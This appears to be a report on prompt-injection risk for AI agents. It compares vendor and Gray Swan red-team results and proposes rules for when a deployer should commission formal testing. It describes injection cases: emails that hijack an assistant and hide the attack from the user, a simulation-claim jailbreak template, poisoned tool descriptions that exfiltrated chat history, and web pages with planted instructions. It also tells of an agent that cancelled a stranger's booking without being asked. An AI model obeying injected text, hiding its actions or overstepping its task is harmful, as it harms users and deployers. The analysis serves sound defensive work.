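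A large gap is a good reason to ask what one of the tests missed, but it doesn't measure danger, because neither number reflects what the agent can do. A 3-point rise matters far more for an assistant that pays invoices than for one that summarises them. A deployer could set a similar gate on its own test results, but it would have to base the number on the harm it is trying to prevent.

### Gaming, ageing rules and small deployers

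Companies can game a fixed trigger. A maker can stop training just below a compute threshold, and a deployer can split one large change into several small ones or call a new tool a change of settings. The card industry limits this by requiring a test after any significant change and at least every 12 months, so a company that claims none of its changes was significant can only delay the test. That works well for a business whose systems change slowly. The delay matters more for an agent, which can gain several tools in a year and, if hijacked, can empty an account in an afternoon.

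A company that writes its own rule can also change it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk". The text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is narrower, allowing the company to adjust its safeguards in that situation only if it announces the change, judges that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase and stays more protective than the rival. But OpenAI makes those judgements itself. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would need to provide.

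Rules also go out of date. The European Commission is already reviewing its compute threshold. The same commentary described OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as sounding extremely high, but Astra met it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it needed to go beyond the framework. Axios covered the planned revision in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

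This is better evidence for revising rules than for doing without them. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training or test run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new trigger combines capability with tool access, which the old thresholds didn't do. Because the old framework was public, outsiders could also compare what OpenAI did in August with what it had promised, which they couldn't have done if the company had decided privately case by case.

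The objection about cost to small deployers is harder to answer. A company whose assistant gains a tool every month can't hire skilled attackers 12 times a year. Lawmakers usually respond with exemptions. DORA excuses the smallest firms from threat-led testing, and the EU's 2026 amendment eased some requirements for certain categories of business. But a company's size is a poor guide to how much its agent can do. A ten-person bookkeeping firm might let an assistant pay bills for hundreds of clients, while a large manufacturer might use one only to summarise meetings.

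Sorting the agent's actions by risk is fairer than sorting companies by size. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, did this before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the rest, which includes security changes. Dayos used the scores to limit what the agent may do, but a deployer could use similar scores to list which new tools require a formal test. If the deployer also put that list in its contracts, customers could check whether it had followed the list.

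## How platform protections compare, and how far their results carry over

Vendors and outside testers now publish many injection results, some with attack success rates well below 1%. A deployer whose tools require a formal test may be able to rely on these results instead of testing its own agent, depending on how the attackers worked and how closely the agent they attacked resembles the deployer's.

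### The competition on 2025 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the competition that CAISI had summarised. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. These were 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their makers have since released newer ones. Gray Swan ran the competition with advice from several labs and from the American and British government AI institutes. Anthropic proposed it, and Anthropic's models performed best. However, participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't have favoured one company's.

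Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents and 8 used agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a fake marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. Attackers could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

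In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Many users read only that reply because the full record of tool calls is long and hard to follow. If the reply says that nothing in the inbox is urgent, for example, the user has no reason to check the record.

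This requirement makes the published success rates lower than the rates at which models took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but its reply hid only 23.7% of its harmful actions, which implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The published rates are a fair guide for an assistant that summarises mail, since the user may act on a false summary only if it looks normal. The rates of harmful action matter more for an assistant that pays invoices, because the money is gone whether or not the reply mentions it.

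More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was $-0.31$, so attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance ($p = 0.3$). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The most likely explanation is that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

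The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. Participants could reuse a trick from one model on another, which may make attacks seem to transfer better than they do. The pattern is still plausible, because someone attacking a weak model can stop at the first crude text that works, while a successful attack on a strong model has to exploit a more general weakness. One template, based on the claim that the agent is inside a simulation, worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

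### Newer models on Gray Swan's attacks

Gray Swan has turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark it updates. Its usual metric is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds in a scenario, averaged over scenarios.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan ran both sets of tests, using 1,804 attacks for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI, drawn from much the same competitions. Public figures from two labs are seldom more comparable. Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 ran without its prompt injection safeguards, so the difference in safeguards doesn't explain Fable 5.1's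 lead.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing results itself. The news site iAfrica reports that its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Two open-weight models did far worse, with rates of 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, but without a vendor's hosted service around the model, it must supply every safeguard itself.

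The tracker's 2.3% for Argon and the earlier 1.0% for Fable 5.1 don't show which model is better, because the attacks may have changed in between, and that can affect the rate considerably. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The September test also let other safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, but on Fable 5 those requests were slightly less likely to end in a successful attack, so they can't explain the increase in its rate.

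Most of these comparisons depend on Gray Swan, whose independence is open to question. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian report on the company, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the labs it works for. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the new benchmarks with NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's model came last for injection, which is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favor the companies it works with. A bigger concern is that one company chose the attacks behind so many of the published figures. If its contestants overlooked a kind of attack, the results from Anthropic, OpenAI and the tracker could all be too optimistic in the same way.

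### One model in several environments

The September system card for Fable 5.1 is unusually detailed, and its results vary greatly with the attacker and the environment. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Gray Swan's Shade, again with 200 attempts at each scenario. The coding results also cover an earlier version of Shade, which was trained less and on less varied attacks. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers. In the table, "safeguards" means injection scanning and, for browsing, also the action classifier.

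| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios beaten, off | Scenarios beaten, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

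The model and the 40 scenarios were the same in both coding tests, so the attack success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87% because the attacker was better. Safeguards cut the stronger attacker's successes by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one, since it trained on the test scenarios. Even so, a deployer who had seen only the earlier result would have thought the model much safer for coding than it was.

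The weakest environment also depends on which attacks are used. On the fixed list of competition attacks, Fable 5.1 did worst at computer use, with a 4.1% attack success rate within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Against Shade, coding was by far the weakest and computer use was among the strongest. A deployer therefore can't treat a low rate on one test as proof that coding agents, for example, are generally safer.

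No single Claude model is safest everywhere. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 is the more capable model. In computer use, Fable 5.1 was safer, with a rate of 0.07% compared with 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Results also depend on settings. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 in computer use was 0.18% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and 3.57% without it. Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some earlier results because a change to the API had turned thinking on by default. A similar change could alter a deployer's own agent without anyone on the team deciding to change it.

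The card's most encouraging results appear to be the zero success rates for browsing attacks. The Decoder had already reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the September test, attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards and never with auto mode on. However, the red-teamers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer ones. The test clearly shows that the safeguards stop attacks that would otherwise work, but it doesn't show how they would fare against someone who had spent a week studying auto mode.

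### Why 0.963 and 31.5% can't be compared

In spring 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared four vendors' published injection results and found no two alike. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, while Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser 31.5% of the time. A buyer comparing those numbers would probably choose GPT-5.5.

The results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can't be meaningfully compared, because the attacks had so little in common. OpenAI used attacks it already knew, delivered through connectors, which link the model to other services. Anthropic used professional red-teamers, who had 10 tries in each of 129 browser environments and, in VentureBeat's account, adapted as they went. If GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 means that it resisted 96.3% of attacks, then 3.7% succeeded. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% with its safeguards off and 0.5% with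 them on, so GPT-5.5 would look more than eight times safer or seven times worse, depending on which figure is used.

OpenAI's score was more useful for comparing its own models. GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998 and the newer model scored lower, so the share of successful attacks apparently rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. By September, OpenAI had dropped the connector test because recent models scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

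The table compares what the vendors disclosed. The spring entries and Meta's follow VentureBeat, and the September entries follow the two system cards.

| Vendor and system | Environments | Attacker | Unit | Safeguards | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Adaptive | Successful attempts; scenarios beaten | Off and on | Gray Swan; one-week bounty |
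| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | The same four | Adaptive for coding and computer use; fixed lists for the competition benchmark and browser | Successful attempts; scenarios beaten; chance within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Off for the competition benchmark; otherwise off and on | Gray Swan |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Connectors | Fixed list | Robustness score | No separate figures | None for injection |
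| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's own agent tests; coding, tool use, computer use | GPT-Red; fixed list for the competition benchmark | Queries resisted; chance within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | On for the competition benchmark | Gray Swan |
| Google, Gemini 3 (spring 2026) | None published for injection | None | None | None | None found |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo's 97 tasks | Fixed list | Attack success rate | Off and on | None found |

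Meta reports results for its guardrails, which together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. A buyer can infer little from these results about how well a particular Meta model would resist attacks in a particular product.

Google has disclosed more at other times. SecurityWeek described a 2025 test in which an adaptive attacker's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 217-page safety report. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its summary's claim that the model resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". He judges Argon's resistance to injection world class, but complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. He also accuses Google of comparing Argon on each measure with whichever older Gemini model made it look better.

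Even one vendor's figures for one model need care, because they can vary widely by type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and its indirect attacks 3.77%, about 75 times as often. A salesperson could truthfully quote the lower figure as the model's prompt-injection rate, but the email assistant's deployer needs the higher one because attacks that arrive in emails are indirect.

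### From the vendor's test to the deployer's agent

A product's safeguards don't come with the API, so a company that calls Opus 4.8 from its own program should start from the 31.5%, not the 0.5% that Anthropic measured in its own products. VentureBeat advises buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which figure applies to their integration.

A deployer's tools and data can make as much difference as the safeguards. Results from May 2026 show this for five models on LivePI, a benchmark that sorts attacks by the channel they arrive through. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, attack success rates ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, the rate was 100% for all five. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but a difference between 2% and 100% for the same model is too large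 to be chance. A company that chose Opus 4.6 for its email result and then let the assistant read a staff chat channel would have been relying on a rate that didn't apply to that channel. The combined rates in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, which ran from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, would also have hidden the group-chat weakness.

*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as business agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in more than half of them. Alice, which published the benchmark, is a commercial AI safety company and benefits if buyers worry. The scenarios were also meant to be hard, and a different way of scoring could account for part of the result. Even allowing for these factors, the failure rates are far above the low single-digit percentages that the best models achieve on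 Gray Swan's attacks.

A model may resist attacks best in settings that look like its training. In the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time in coding scenarios and 4.82% in tool-use ones. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is partly because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which resemble the data that makers use for safety training. If they are right, a vendor's good average is least reliable for something like a payment tool that a company wrote last month. The company's instructions also affect how well the model resists attacks. If the company tells the email assistant to handle routine requests from suppliers without asking anyone, the assistant has a reason to obey some of the text in an email, and the forged invoice only needs to look like a routine request. A vendor that tests with its own instructions won't find that weakness.

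Results are also specific to a model version. Newer versions usually resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's connector test, and Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding less well than Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1's cyberattack classifier sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, which therefore answered 95% of the requests in the test with the earlier coding attacker. The 9.26% in the table is thus mostly a result for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic made the classifier less sensitive, the rate could change a good deal even though the product would still be called Fable 5.1.

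A model tends to score better on a benchmark whose attacks were designed for other models. Participants in Gray Swan's competitions attack the models available at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that those models usually score worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competition. Anthropic now excludes the targeted models from its comparison, which makes it fairer but means that nobody tuned the attacks to any Claude model in it. Some of the attacks will still work. Zou reported in 2025 that 15–50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition transferred between models. But a criminal who practises on the deployer's own model can tune attacks to it and doesn't have to rely on transfer.

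OpenAI's results suggest that training against one attacker helps less against others. OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red to test them. On that test, the share of successful hidden attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly threefold. The units differ, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. If 15 attempts were independent, OpenAI's own figures would imply

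$$1-(1-0.0377)^{15} \approx 44\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.0021)^{15} \approx 3\%,$$

which is still about a 14-fold improvement. Astra is better than Sol on both tests, so the progress is real. A deployer should expect to see an improvement closer to Gray Swan's, because the people attacking its assistant won't be using GPT-Red either.

### What a deployer may infer

A bad test result carries over to a deployer's own agent more reliably than a good one. If known attacks succeed against a model 94.3% of the time within 15 tries, a deployer should assume that the same attacks can hijack its agent, unless something outside the model stops them. The deployer doesn't need a formal test to decide against giving that agent a payment tool with no protection beyond the model itself. A rate of 2.3% wouldn't justify giving the agent the tool on those terms, because the agent may have a channel or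 another tool that the test left out.

Published results are good enough for drawing up a shortlist. When the same tester has run the same attacks on two models, with the same number of attempts and comparable safeguards, a large difference probably means that one is harder to hijack in most uses. A buyer could reasonably prefer Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol on that basis, particularly since Astra did better in two quite different tests. A 0.2-point difference is not a good reason to choose Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 4 Carbon. VentureBeat recommends asking each vendor for the success rate in the environment the buyer will use, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker. If the vendor has no figure for that environment, the buyer should treat the model as untested there.

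An employee who uses Anthropic's browser agent with auto mode on can reasonably take the result of zero successful attacks in 110 scenarios as a sign that ordinary attacks will rarely work. The company with the stage 4 email assistant can use the vendor's figures to choose a model and to guess where attackers are likely to get through, but not to estimate how often the assistant would pay a forged invoice.

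## Which change in an agent should trigger formal testing

The email assistant usually changes a piece at a time. The company gives it a browser one month and a payment tool some months later. In between, the company switches models, adds users and rewords the standing instructions. The company can't hire skilled attackers to test every change, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes require formal testing.

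Five conditions could trigger formal testing: an increase in the number of tools, the addition of a certain kind of tool, the presence of all three Rule of Two properties, a more capable model, and more autonomy or wider use. Each sometimes prompts unnecessary testing and sometimes fails to prompt testing when the danger has grown.

### Counting tools and counting paths

The number of tools an agent has is easy to count, but it is a poor trigger for formal testing. If a company required a test whenever an agent passed ten tools, adding a calculator, a clock and a currency converter could trigger one, even though these are of no use to an attacker. The rule would miss a settings change that let the agent email anyone instead of only colleagues, because the number of tools would stay the same.

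An attacker needs both a way in (a source) and a way out (a sink), so it makes more sense to count pairs of sources and sinks. An agent with $m$ sources and $n$ sinks has $m \times n$ paths if text from every source can influence every sink. The email assistant's sources are mail and, from stage 2, the web. Its sinks are web requests from stage 2, outgoing mail and calendar edits from stage 3, and payments and code from stage 4. The table assumes that stage 1 needs three tools (to search the inbox, open a message and open an attachment) and that each later ability needs one more.

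| Version of the assistant | Tools | Sources | Sinks | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Stage 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Stage 4 with a calculator, clock and currency converter | 11 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Stage 4 with access to read the staff chat | 9 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The three harmless tools add no paths. The chat reader can't send, pay or change anything, but it adds five paths because text from the chat can now reach every sink the assistant already had.

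The count gives every path the same weight, so an email that gets the agent to move a meeting counts as much as one that gets it to pay a criminal. The count also depends on a complete list of sources and sinks. For example, Stage 1 has no paths only if the mail program blocks images and links that the model writes, and if an assistant saves notes, those notes are another source. The count shows whether a change has opened a new path, but the company still has to assess how much harm an attacker could do through it.

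A tool can also be a source before the agent calls it, because the agent reads the tool's description. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company, of a tool that offered a "random fact of the day". The tool's description later changed to include instructions about a separate WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so approval did not prevent the attack.

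This also happens outside demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a November 2026 report in which the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components. These included MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, and 22% of the servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. Because that figure covers only flagged servers, it doesn't show how common the problem is overall. But a company that adds an outside supplier's tool should count the supplier as a source.

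### Irreversible and outward-facing tools

A trigger based on the kind of tool would require a test when an agent first gets a tool that can send something outside the company or do something irreversible. This works fairly well for the email assistant. It would require a test at stage 2 if the company recognises that a web address can carry data out, and another for payments if the rule treats them separately.

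A trigger based only on tool access leads to needless formal red-teaming when an agent has a dangerous tool but reads nothing from strangers. A payroll agent that pays staff from the company's own records can move a lot of money, but outsiders have no way to send it text. Ordinary software tests and a payment limit would probably protect that agent better than a red team attempting prompt injection.

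The rule misses new sources. It wouldn't trigger testing for the staff chat reader, which is neither irreversible nor outward-facing, even though the reader adds five paths. A new channel can be much weaker than the old ones, as group chat was on the LivePI benchmark.

A tool's name can also mislead, so a company has to find out what the tool can do before classifying it. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who asked his agent to book a gym class and, when he was fourth on the waiting list, asked whether it could move him up. While testing what it could do, the agent cancelled the booking of the person in first place and couldn't restore it. Nobody had attacked the agent. It was able to cancel a stranger's booking with a tool most people would call harmless because the gym's software never checked whose reservation was being cancelled.

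### All three properties at once

The Rule of Two suggests formally testing an agent when a single session first combines untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally.

This trigger is needlessly strict with narrow tools. Suppose the stage 1 assistant gets a tool that replies to every sender with one fixed sentence, "We have received your message." The assistant now has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail, has access to the inbox and communicates externally. But the company has fixed the wording and the recipient, so a hidden instruction can't put private data into the reply.

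The rule's greater weakness is that it triggers testing only once. The assistant has all three properties by stage 2 and still has them at stage 4, when the paths have risen from 2 to 10 and an attacker can take money as well as data. A company that tested at stage 2 could add the payment tool without triggering the rule again. The rule works as a minimum condition for taking an agent's risks seriously, but it needs a second trigger for agents that already meet it.

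### Capability, autonomy and scale

Under safety frameworks and the EU AI Act, a model's capability, or the computing power used to train it, determines when its maker must act. If a company that deploys an agent used a capability trigger, it would have to run formal tests after giving its stage 1 assistant a better model, even though the assistant would still have no sink. It would not have to run them after connecting a payment tool to the model it already used.

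More capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack, so it is safer to watch for any change in which model answers. The vendor can make that change without telling the deployer. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 with safeguards off, 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a request is flagged, which happened in 11% of attempts. A deployer who watched only for more capable models would have ignored Opus 4.8.

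Autonomy means how much an agent does before a person checks its work. A trigger based on autonomy would require testing if the company let the stage 1 assistant prepare summaries overnight, even though this creates no new path. It would not require testing for a new payment tool if a person had to approve each payment, even though most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a dangerous command. Removing an "approve" button can therefore change the risk less than a manager would expect, because the larger change may have come when the company added the tool and relied on the button.

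The scale of an agent's deployment affects how many chances an attacker gets, but it is a poor guide to whether an attack is possible. A trigger based on scale would require formal testing when a company extended an assistant from ten mailboxes to a thousand, which is unnecessary if the assistant can only search for free meeting rooms. The trigger would also miss a payment assistant that serves only the finance director, even though an attacker could steal a large sum through that one mailbox.

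### How repeated attempts add up

If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. This is close to $kp$ while $kp$ is small, so ten attempts then carry nearly ten times the risk of one. The table compares the formula with the scenario-averaged rates from Gray Swan's tests that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

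| Model | 1 attempt, measured | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The measured rates all grow more slowly than the formula predicts, but rounding can explain the difference for Fable 5.1. Anthropic counted 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives 0.7% after 10 attempts and 1.0% after 15, which match the measurements. Five successes are too few to show whether the attempts were independent. Rounding doesn't quite explain the difference for Opus 5, because even 0.35%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.4%, gives 5.1% after 15 attempts.

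In older models with higher attack success rates, the chance of a breach clearly rises more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attack in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against that model, ten succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred 63%. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Eight independent attempts would have reached 79%.

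Growth slows partly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula would give a 63% success rate after 100 attempts. The attacker would actually succeed in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 43% overall. As attempts succeed in the vulnerable scenarios, the remaining scenarios are mostly ones where the attacker has no chance.

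Attack attempts also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried new attacks. At worst, these hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools rewording tricks that had already worked. One tool had passed its own check for variety by changing capital letters. If a hundred attempts are rewordings of three ideas, a model that resists the three ideas will probably resist all hundred.

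An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Jain and colleagues' attackers did so against two of the models, winning no battles in the first round but some by the fifteenth. A deployer should therefore treat the formula as a rough guide to how fast risk can accumulate, and use measured results from repeated attempts where they exist.

In early 2025, attackers needed far fewer attempts to make models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, a month-long contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. A single attack made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios,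 depending on the model, and ten attacks raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so an attack in a random email would have succeeded less often, even in early 2025.

In the contest, indirect attacks also succeeded much more often than direct ones, in 27.1% of sessions compared with 5.7%. For actions that the agent's instructions prohibited, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Contestants chose their own methods, and one category of scenario had no indirect results, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But OpenAI's 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that indirect attacks are more effective. This is another reason to trigger formal testing when an agent starts to read a new kind of outside content, even if its tools and users stay the same.

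### What an attack costs on average and in a bad month

Scale matters more once an assistant can lose money. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Each mailbox receives one attack a month, 1% of attacks succeed, and a success costs $200,000. The expected loss per mailbox is then

$$1 \times 0.01 \times \$200{,}000 = \$2{,}000 \text{ a month}.$$

If a formal test leads to fixes that halve the success rate of attacks, it saves $1,000 a month for a company with one mailbox and $1 million a month for a company with a thousand. A $20,000 test would pay for itself in 20 months at the first company and in less than a day at the second. The agent's design is the same at both, so a trigger based only on tools would treat them alike.

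The result depends on the assumptions, and a company rarely has good estimates for any of them. If attacks arrive ten times as often, the saving is ten times as large. The test saves nothing if it finds no weakness or if nobody fixes what it finds.

The company with one mailbox loses an average of $2,000 a month, but that average comes from a 1% chance each month of losing $200,000. Over a year, it has an 11% chance of at least one such loss, which could bankrupt a small business.

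For a thousand mailboxes, how much the monthly loss varies depends on whether the attacks succeed independently. If they do, about ten succeed each month, and in most months the company loses between $0.8 million and $3.2 million. But the mailboxes share a model, instructions and a payment tool. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. In the extreme case, each month's email works on every mailbox or on none, so the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $200 million. The average loss is still $2 million a month, but few companies could survive losing $200 million at once.

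A company should therefore estimate its loss in the worst plausible month as well as in an average one. It may need a limit on payments more than a test. If the payment system allowed no more than $50,000 a day to new accounts across all mailboxes, the loss in a 30-day month couldn't exceed $1.5 million, however many agents the email hijacked.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is still little published evidence on how often real attackers hide instructions for AI agents in web pages. In April 2026, Google described a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2–3 billion web pages. A program looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", Gemini classified each passage by purpose, and people checked the results. Most matches from a simple search were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

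Much of the rest was mild. Some site owners played pranks on AI assistants or tried to make them recommend a business, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the reader's files. These were mostly crude and apparently the work of individuals experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of malicious pages, so a deployer can't use the study to estimate how often a browsing agent would encounter one. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is the email assistant's main source.

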